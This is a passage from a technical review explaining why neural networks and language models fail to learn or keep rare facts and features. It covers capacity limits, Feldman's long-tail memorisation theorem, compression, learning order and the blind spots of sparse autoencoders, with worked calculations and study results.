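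In another experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many steps and added enough examples afterward to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something about the task each time it appeared but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it the next time.

A narrow network still makes errors on the common tasks, so the gradients from those tasks (the adjustments that training makes to reduce error) stay large and overwrite what the network has learned about the rare task. A wide network has little error left on the common tasks, so their gradients become small. The theory predicts that a rare feature survives only if it is more valuable than the least valuable common feature the network has kept.

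Training can therefore reach the best division by forgetting, since forgetting removes the features that the best network would leave out. Forgetting also explains why frequency mattered more than the number of appearances in the biography experiments, because a model has more time between appearances to forget a rarer fact. But the proof covers only linear networks and unrelated tasks. Huang and colleagues inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and found the same pattern. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, and gradients interfered less with one another in those models. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the language models divided their storage in the best way.

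The number of appearances a model needs to memorise a sequence also varies. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), sequences further down the frequency ranking needed fewer appearances, probably because the models became more efficient at memorising during training. For 12-layer models of every size, the number was roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.7, but the pattern extended to rarer sequences in larger models. A figure such as 508 appearances is therefore specific to a particular model and training run.

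### Popular and obscure facts in released models

For most released models, researchers can't count how often a fact appeared in the training data, so they rely on indirect measures of popularity. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with monthly view counts for the relevant Wikipedia pages. They looked for the popularity above which a model answered at least 60 per cent of questions correctly. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though at different rates. A single power law also fitted 30 models from several families reasonably well and predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which they had left out of the fit.

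Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They measured a topic's popularity by the number of papers about it. For 16 models with known sizes, the quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

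Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Model size and popularity together explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality, while size alone explained 42 per cent.

Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 named, the median citation count was 2,419 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. The smallest models often repeated familiar names. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

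By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a roughly 1,600-fold drop in the number of papers, far more than the 14-fold drop in frequency in the biography experiments. The two figures measure different things, because additional papers on a topic mostly introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones. They would be consistent if the frequency of an individual fact grew slightly faster than the cube root of the number of papers. Smith and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

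They also interpret their results differently from Gu and colleagues. In their account, a model may store a rare fact as a signal too weak to recover through interference from other facts. Larger models have less interference, so in this account too, they can reliably recall less popular facts. Data on popularity and accuracy therefore can't show whether a model hasn't stored a fact or has stored it but has trouble retrieving it.

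Accuracy rises with model size even for facts much rarer than those in most tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* used 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, some about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Newer models didn't answer significantly more of these questions correctly than older models of the same size, although they are better at reasoning. The selection of questions probably strengthened the relation somewhat, because it removed those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

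In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text that comes before each fact on the page, typically about 100 words. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in this familiar setting. They counted it as known if the model also usually gave the right answer to each of four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

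Larger models in the Gemma 3 family stored far more of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85 per cent of them, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23 per cent. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to store only 2 to 5 per cent, but they could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of the facts.

The gap between storing facts and recalling them was greatest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second. When it could reason before answering, its recall of the rare facts rose by about 20 percentage points.

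Large models therefore store many of the rare facts they get wrong, so a popularity threshold based on ordinary questions overstates how much is missing. This is consistent with the storage theory, which predicts that a large enough model will hold even fairly rare facts. Wikipedia facts are also relatively prominent, and even the largest open model in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* could not reliably identify the least-cited researchers' field and a real piece of their work. The large encoding failures in the Gemma 3 family suggest that small models never stored many of the facts they get wrong.

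## When memorising rare cases in long-tailed data lowers error

A model with limited storage can do best by leaving out rare facts, but a model with storage to spare can keep them without giving up anything else. Whether it should depends on whether keeping them helps on new data. Image classifiers typically fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples, including mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50 to 80 per cent of new images right. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why fitting the training data this closely can be the best strategy, although machine learning courses usually teach that memorising individual examples is the opposite of learning general patterns.

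### What a single appearance reveals

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, and the rest form a long tail of rare ones. The learning algorithm isn't given their frequencies in advance, and it can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on one of them.

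In a sample of n examples (n is here the sample size, not the number of features), many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency near 1/n, so new data will probably contain more of them. Others are outliers, so rare that they will almost certainly not reappear. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

A learner memorises a label, in Feldman's definition, if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if the example were missing from the training set. The theorem gives the cost of not fitting such examples. In its simplest form each subpopulation is a single point, which we can call a case, and all labels are correct:

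expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × U

U is the expected number of cases that appear once in the sample and that the trained model still gets wrong. If p is the frequency of a case, then

τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the frequencies a case might have. The probability that a case of frequency p appears exactly once is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a case, given that it appeared once. The proof relies on the labels being independent of the frequencies. A wrong label on a once-seen case then adds that case's expected frequency to the error, whatever the label is. The full theorem has a similar term for cases seen twice, three times and so on.

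In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common case has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 cases and n = 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only example of their case, and the expected frequency of such a case, τ₁, is about 0.47/n. With ten equally likely labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

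Two extensions bring the theorem closer to real data. If some labels are wrong, fitting an example seen only once still lowers error as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other, although the benefit shrinks as the gap to the next most likely label narrows. Since real images almost never recur exactly, Feldman also proves a version in which fitting one example changes the predictions for similar ones. The benefit then depends on how strongly fitting an example affects predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.

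### An example with known frequencies

One of Feldman's own examples has only two frequencies. Half of the data come from n/2 atypical cases with frequency 1/n each, and the other half from n²/2 outliers with frequency 1/n². Each case has one of two equally likely labels, and no label gives a clue to any other. For n = 1,000, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Atypical cases | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
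| Number of cases | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number seen exactly once | 184 | 500 |
| Combined frequency of those seen once | 18.4% | 0.05% |

About 684 cases appear once, and only 27 per cent of them are worth remembering. The average frequency of all 684, τ₁, is 0.27/n, or 0.00027. If the learner guesses on all of them, it gets half wrong, so U is 342 and its error is about 9.2 percentage points above the minimum (342 × 0.00027).

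A learner given the frequencies could ignore the 500 outliers, which would raise its error by only 0.025 percentage points. Without the frequencies, it can benefit from the 184 useful labels only by memorising the outliers' labels as well.

The argument holds only if some cases have frequencies near 1/n. If we replace the 500 atypical cases with ten cases of frequency 1/20, each of the ten will appear about 50 times. Every case seen once is then an outlier, and ignoring them all adds almost nothing to the error. Feldman proves more generally that τ₁ is negligible when the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/n.

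In the original example, a learner with enough capacity lowers its expected error by fitting every rare case it has seen, even though most of them are useless. Rarity alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring these cases. There must also be a limit on capacity or another constraint, such as a privacy rule that prevents the model from depending too much on any one person's data.

### Too little data and too little capacity

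The same example separates errors due to scarce data from errors due to limited capacity. About 816 different cases appear in the sample, 132 of them more than once. The repeated cases are almost certainly atypical, so storing the label of one lowers the expected error by 0.05 percentage points. Storing the label of a case seen only once lowers it by about 0.013 points. A model with limited capacity should therefore store the repeated cases first, following the same marginal-value rule that determines how a layer's dimensions are divided.

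| Labels the model can store | Best use of the room | Expected error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50.0 |
| 132 | Cases seen more than once | 43.4 |
| 474 | Those, and half of the cases seen once | 38.8 |
| 816 | Every case seen | 34.2 |
| 5,000 | Every case seen | 34.2 |

Up to 816 labels, a larger model makes fewer errors. Beyond that, all remaining errors are on cases that never appeared in the sample, so only more data can reduce them.

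More data also reduces the capacity a model needs. With 5,000 examples instead of 1,000, nearly all the atypical cases appear at least twice and almost every case seen once is an outlier, so the learner can tell which rare cases to neglect. A model that stores only the roughly 486 repeated cases has an error of 26 per cent, well below the lowest error a model of any size can reach with 1,000 examples. Memorising the 2,500 once-seen cases as well would lower the error by less than one percentage point.

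Small groups in the data can have higher error both because they have fewer examples and because a limit on memorisation affects them more. Feldman calculated these effects for ten labels and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. With 50,000 examples, the lowest achievable error is about 1.8 per cent, and a certain limit on memorisation adds 1.5 percentage points. For a second group with as many subpopulations but only 10,000 examples, the lowest error is 11.3 per cent, and the same limit adds 3.5 points. A model trained on both groups under this limit would therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy on the smaller one.

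### The price of the tail in bits

So far, memorising a case has meant storing one label, but a real example contains far more information than that. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked how much of that information a model has to keep.

In one task, each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. An example consists of the first part of the string, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. Noise flips some of the bits. If the learner has seen only one example from a subpopulation, that example is its only information about the string, and it can't know which bit it will have to predict for a new example. To predict as well as possible, it has to keep nearly the whole example.

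Suppose there are 10,000 equally frequent subpopulations, 10,000 training examples and strings of 1,000 bits. About 3,680 subpopulations appear exactly once, and their examples contain about 500 bits each, or 1.84 million bits in total. As a model's error approaches the minimum, the information it holds about these examples must approach 1.84 million bits. If noise flips one bit in ten, nearly half of that information describes the noise. The learner can't discard the noise because a single example doesn't show which bits are wrong.

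Without noise, memorising an example seen once lowers the error on its subpopulation from 1/2 to about 1/4. The subpopulation makes up 1/10,000 of the data, so using 500 bits to store the example lowers the overall error by about 0.000025, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per bit. A model with no spare capacity should drop the example if the same bits would lower the error more elsewhere.

In a second task, a few positions of each string identify its subpopulation and the rest are random. After one example, the learner can't tell which positions matter, so an accurate model again needs a number of bits proportional to d for each subpopulation. After roughly log d examples, the positions that never change stand out, and the model can keep a few of them and forget the rest. The storage needed then grows with log d instead of d. A learner with too little data can therefore run short of capacity, because it has to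 store details that more examples would let it discard.

In both tasks, the subpopulations are unrelated. Real images have much in common with one another, as do real sentences, which should reduce the memory needed to store rare cases. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold when subpopulations are related, but they did not prove any.

### Which memorised images help

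Feldman's theorem doesn't show whether real networks benefit from memorisation. Measuring this directly would require retraining a network many times without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used less computation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training set. For every training image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. The difference in accuracy on that image measured memorisation, and the difference on a test image measured the training image's influence on it.

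On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing an equally large random selection.

The theory predicts more specifically that a memorised image should help with the few test images that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang therefore looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They found only 35 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variation. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those were each paired with only one training image.

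Next they removed the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 and trained 100 networks with them and 100 without.

| Test images | Accuracy with the influential images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 most affected | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The affected images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost overall, so the removed images helped almost only with the images they were paired with. This is strong evidence for the theory's mechanism, though part of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4, less than a fifth of the total, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Most of the other pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

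The networks also memorised many images besides the influential ones. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, but at most 1,015 appeared in a high-influence pair. The rest may be useless outliers, as in the example with two frequencies, or they may each help a little with many images. Some may also help with images that the test set does not include.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suppresses memorisation during training with a penalty that prevents a network from fitting random labels. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, a network trained with this penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose and sometimes fell. This agrees with Feldman's theory, but such a strong penalty may also interfere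 with other ways of learning from a few examples.

Memorising a rare case may also help on examples outside its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that a learner which fits all its training data can recover many features that appeared only a few times and then handle new combinations of them. Feldman's formula leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the value of fitting rare cases.

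Language models distilled from a teacher show that not all memorisation is useful. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), students memorised less of their training text than ordinarily trained models and performed better on new text. The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which applies when the learner has no other way to infer the answer. A student also receives the teacher's probabilities for each word, and may learn general patterns from them that it would otherwise have to extract from single examples.

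### What compressed networks lose

If capacity is what allows a network to keep rare cases, reducing it should affect those cases first. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested this on image classifiers with two kinds of compression. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, in this case gradually during training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. The researchers trained 30 networks for each setting and recorded the test images on which the most common prediction differed from that of 30 uncompressed networks. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. The results for ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, were:

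| Compression | Accuracy (per cent) | Classes affected | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights and calculations in 8 bits | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

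Removing 90 per cent of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only four percentage points, but the losses were concentrated in a minority of classes.

Even uncompressed networks got only about 40 per cent of the affected images right. In a study, 85 participants judged that 20 per cent of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others. About 59 per cent of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and 44 per cent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 per cent.

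The images that changed were therefore a mixture of hard but valid cases and cases with no clear answer. A network loses little by dropping the unclear cases. About 2,000 predictions changed even with 16-bit weights, which hardly affect accuracy, so many of the changes probably involve images for which the networks gave their top classes nearly equal scores. The ImageNet results also don't measure how rare each image's subpopulation is, so they show that pruning affects atypical images most, but not that it affects the rarest ones most.

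In language models, researchers can estimate frequency more directly, but their results seem to conflict. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that compressed models usually retained broad academic knowledge better than obscure knowledge about particular characters and people. The gap was small under quantisation and larger when compression removed weights. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and found that accuracy often fell proportionally more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones.

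Part of the difference comes from how the loss is measured. A group whose accuracy falls from 50 to 40 per cent keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy, while one that falls from 20 to 17 per cent keeps 85 per cent. The popular group can therefore lose a larger share of its accuracy and remain more accurate, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments until compression made the models useless.

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways, including pruning, quantisation and random noise. They looked only at facts that the intact models knew, and counted how often each answer occurred in a large, openly available collection of training text. For questions about capital cities, the capital's frequency predicted whether the fact survived, even among countries mentioned equally often. The country's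 frequency had little or no effect once they held the capital's frequency constant. Popularity rankings such as those used by Wu and colleagues measure how popular the subject of the question is, so they can miss the loss of rare answers.

Facts about capitals tended to survive damage better when the country and its capital occurred together more often. The median rank correlation was 0.42, and the correlation was positive in all eight models. In a control task, where the answer was a code given in the prompt, answer frequency had almost no effect. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one.

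Random damage removed facts in much the same order as pruning and quantisation. This suggests that rare facts disappear first because they are stored less securely, rather than because compression methods select them as the least valuable. Compressing a finished model is therefore an imperfect substitute for training a smaller one, which could reorganise what it stores. Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks are a closer substitute, because they could adapt as weights were removed.

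Frequency is only one influence on what a model loses, and Wang and Bagci found that the format of the answer mattered more. Damaged models could often still choose the right answer from a list when they could no longer produce it. This may help explain why, in *UniComp* (2026), a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B kept 84 per cent of its score on multiple-choice knowledge tests but only 40 per cent of its score on reasoning tests.

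A model can also keep one part of its knowledge about a rare item and lose another. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that after severe quantisation, small language models still wrote rare words they could no longer define. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were more robust.

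## Other reasons why a rare feature may be missing or seem missing

A network with enough capacity for a rare feature can still lack it. Training may have stopped before the network learned the feature, or reached a poor solution that leaves it out. The network may also represent the feature so weakly that common methods of analysis miss it. Several of these causes affect rare features more than common ones, so finding that most missing features are rare doesn't show that capacity was scarce.

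### Why networks learn common features first

The effect of learning order is easiest to calculate in a linear network. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied one with a single hidden layer and broke the relation between its inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together across the training data.

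If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights are suitable, each mode develops independently of the others. Let u be the strength with which the network currently represents a mode. Then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. The factor u makes learning slow at first, because each layer's weights change in proportion to the weights in the other layer, and both start small. The factor s − u stops the growth once the network represents the mode at full strength. The time needed to get from a small starting value ε to within ε of s is about

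t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so a mode with half the strength takes roughly twice as long to learn.

To relate strength to frequency, suppose the network has to output the value of a feature that is either 0 or 1 and active with probability p. If the corresponding input has variance 1, as the derivation requires, the strength of the mode is √(p(1 − p)). Features with frequencies of 50, 10 and 1 per cent then have strengths of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a starting value of 0.001, the equation gives these results:

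| Training time (in units of τ) | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% of full strength | 6% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 57% | 7% |
| 15 | 100% | 96% | 17% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

At time 15, a network with room for all three features represents the first two almost fully and the third only weakly. Saxe and colleagues show that the only stable outcome in a narrow linear network is to keep the strongest modes, so a network with just two hidden units would end up with only the first two features however long it trained. The two networks look similar at time 15, but only the wider one will later learn the third feature.

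A flat loss doesn't prove that training has finished either. The network makes little visible progress on a mode while u is small, so the loss can stay nearly flat for a long time before it drops. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but they expect the resemblance to depend on the problem.

The delay for rare features also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. With Adam, a widely used optimiser, the rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one. In a simplified model of two tasks, the delay under ordinary gradient descent grew roughly in proportion to 1/p. With an optimiser that used only the sign of each gradient, the rare task took at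 most about twice as long, however rare it was. With this optimiser, the common task determines nearly every weight change until the network has learned it, and the rare task determines most of them afterwards.

The simplified model had enough dimensions for both tasks, so the tasks competed for weight updates rather than space. The best use of a fixed capacity is the same under any optimiser, so if a missing feature appears when researchers change only the optimiser, the network must have had room for it.

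### Learning one skill at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea of a learning order to whole language models. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. In their account, well-trained models learn the most useful quanta first. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount when it is relevant, the most useful quanta are those that are relevant most often.

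The theory assumes that the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Any of three resources can then determine how many quanta a model learns:

| Limiting resource | Assumption | Quanta learned | Effect of doubling the resource if α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Each quantum takes the same number of parameters | proportional to N | 2 times as many |
| Training examples, D | Each quantum needs a fixed number of examples | proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) | 1.64 times as many |
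| Training steps, S | Learning time is proportional to 1/frequency | proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | 1.64 times as many |

The missing quanta are the rarest ones in all three cases, so they don't reveal which resource is limiting. To find out, researchers have to change one resource at a time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills, so extra training steps can't replace missing data.

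Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even (their parity). Networks learned most tasks only above a rough threshold of network size or data, and they learned the more frequent tasks first. The results for network size were noisier than those for data. The researchers suggest that the random starting weights may influence which tasks a network learns.

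Language models fit the theory less well. Across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, loss dropped suddenly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by assuming that most predictions depend on several quanta. But skills that models learn gradually would produce the same pattern, so these results don't establish that the skills are discrete.

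The order in which a network learns skills depends on their difficulty as well as their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) derives an approximate rule in which the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. Here p is the fraction of examples that require the skill, and κ measures how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, a network might need x⁸ on every input and still learn to square numbers first, because it can then build x⁸ by squaring three times.

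When Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, it learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They also built two levels of tasks, where each second-level task could build on a first-level one. The network learned the first level first when the second-level tasks were only 1.1 times as frequent, but when they were five times as frequent, it learned most of them directly, before the first-level tasks they could have built on.

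Large language models also acquire skills in a fairly regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested versions of models saved during training, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, even though the models differed in size and training data. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a task that combined simpler ones no earlier than its components.

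The agreement between the models' learning orders fell substantially when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. They compared these orders with each other, but not with how often each skill appears in the training text. Their results therefore support a common learning order, but don't show whether frequency or difficulty produces it.

Another experiment by Minniti and colleagues suggests more directly that a network can lack a skill it has room for. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to turn numerals into English words ("346" into "three hundred forty six"). Few of the 300 training numbers had zeros in the middle, such as 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on numbers of this kind.

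The researchers then wrote a short program for the task and trained a separate model to follow its steps. They used the intermediate results of that model as additional training targets for an ordinary ten-layer transformer:

| Training of the ten-layer transformer | All test numbers correct | Numbers with zeros in the middle correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 61.7% |
| With the additional targets | 94.7% | 89.0% |

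The finished transformer was the same size in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain most of the errors after ordinary training. The 300 examples contained too little information about how to handle these numbers. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on natural language, where no short program describes the whole task.

### Simple features take up more of the representation

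A network can also learn a feature completely and still represent it weakly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several statistically independent features, each with its own output and equally important to the task.

In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. But the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5 per cent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of these experiments for neuroscientists.

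Part of the gap comes from learning order. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest comes from the fact that a network can compute a complicated feature in many ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these leave different patterns in the hidden layer. When the researchers counted every pattern formed by the four relevant bits and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

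Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10 per cent of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent, although the networks output both almost without error. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. An on-off feature with frequency p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 10 per cent. Even if the directions representing the two features had the same length, the common feature would explain almost three times as much variance.

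A shortage of dimensions is unlikely to cause these imbalances, because widening the layers had little effect on the gap between easy and hard features. Deeper networks had larger gaps. The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first.

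To check that the network used the weak signal, Lampinen and colleagues changed the hidden values along the direction associated with one feature. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, as one would expect if the hard feature took up less of the representation.

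A researcher who looks only at the largest patterns in a layer would still miss the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network remained perfectly accurate on the easy feature but was no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

Comparisons between networks can be misleading for the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature that looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. By this measure, a network that computes two features can look as though it computes only one.

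### Poor solutions and accidental sharing

Training sometimes stops at a solution that leaves out a feature even though another solution of the same size would include it and have a lower loss. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found an example in the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues. They used six equally important features, two hidden dimensions and inputs in which exactly one feature was active. They then calculated the loss of several symmetric arrangements:

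| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pentagon; zero output for the sixth feature | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon; best constant output for the sixth feature | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon of all six features | 0.0482 |

The first two losses differ by 0.0069. When p is 1/6, this equals p²/4, the amount by which a network lowers its loss by outputting the best constant instead of zero. The hexagon has a lower loss than either pentagon, so the two dimensions are best used to represent all six features.

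However, Chen and colleagues never saw training move a network from a pentagon to the hexagon. They think it may happen, but with low probability at each step. They started most of their published examples near arrangements of four features to observe changes between solutions. The experiments therefore show that training can get stuck, but not how often this happens from ordinary starting weights.

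The amount of data also affects which arrangement is more likely in a Bayesian analysis, which weights every setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data. An arrangement gets more total weight if it fits better or if many neighbouring settings fit equally well. The pentagon has more such neighbours, because the direction and bias of the sixth feature can vary without changing the outputs. With few examples, this advantage outweighs the hexagon's better fit. The theory predicts a switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in samples of parameter settings it happens between 600 and 700.

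By that point each feature has appeared about a hundred times, so even a feature with many examples can be missing from the most probable solution. The training runs used 1,000 examples, more than enough to make the hexagon more probable than the pentagon. Some runs still stopped at the pentagon because of the path training took, not because they had too little data.

A neuron (a single hidden unit) is polysemantic if it responds to several features. When random starting weights cause this, researchers call it incidental polysemanticity. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that it can occur even when neurons outnumber features.

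A simple calculation shows why collisions are hard to avoid. Suppose each of 100 features settles on a neuron at random:

| Number of neurons | Expected pairs of features on the same neuron | Chance that a given feature shares its neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.5 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 2% |

If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron. Random placement affects common and rare features equally, so it can't explain by itself why the missing features are mostly rare. But when a common feature and a rare one share a neuron, the common one causes most of the neuron's activations, so someone who labels neurons by the inputs that usually activate them could miss the rare one.

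Features can share a neuron without overlapping. Shi and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer can make neurons polysemantic while the feature directions stay at right angles. For example, if two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.

### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

Because features needn't line up with neurons, researchers often use sparse autoencoders to list a language model's features, as Sarkar and Deka did. An autoencoder learns a fixed-size set of directions, called its dictionary, so its capacity is also limited. It can therefore leave out a rare feature that the language model represents.

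The autoencoder's loss is the squared error of the rebuilt hidden state. If we ignore overlaps, including a feature lowers this loss by about its frequency times its average squared strength when active. A feature that is a tenth as strong as another must therefore be a hundred times as frequent to lower the loss equally. Lampinen and colleagues warn that training on this loss favours features with high variance and may leave out others that matter to the model's computations. The autoencoder could miss a feature like the hard one in their experiment, which the network used without error.

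An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing many features. Suppose a model represents 100,000 features equally strongly, with the frequency of the i-th most common one proportional to 1/i. An autoencoder that perfectly captures the 10,000 most common features would account for 81 per cent of the total squared activation while missing 90 per cent of the features.

A larger dictionary should include more of the rare features, but it may still fail to separate the meanings of a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined autoencoders for GPT-2 with about 32,000 and 128,000 entries. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32 per cent of the active entries failed to distinguish between different meanings of the same word, and the proportions were nearly the same for both sizes. An entry that responds to every use of "bank" might therefore not show whether the model separates a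 river bank from a financial one.

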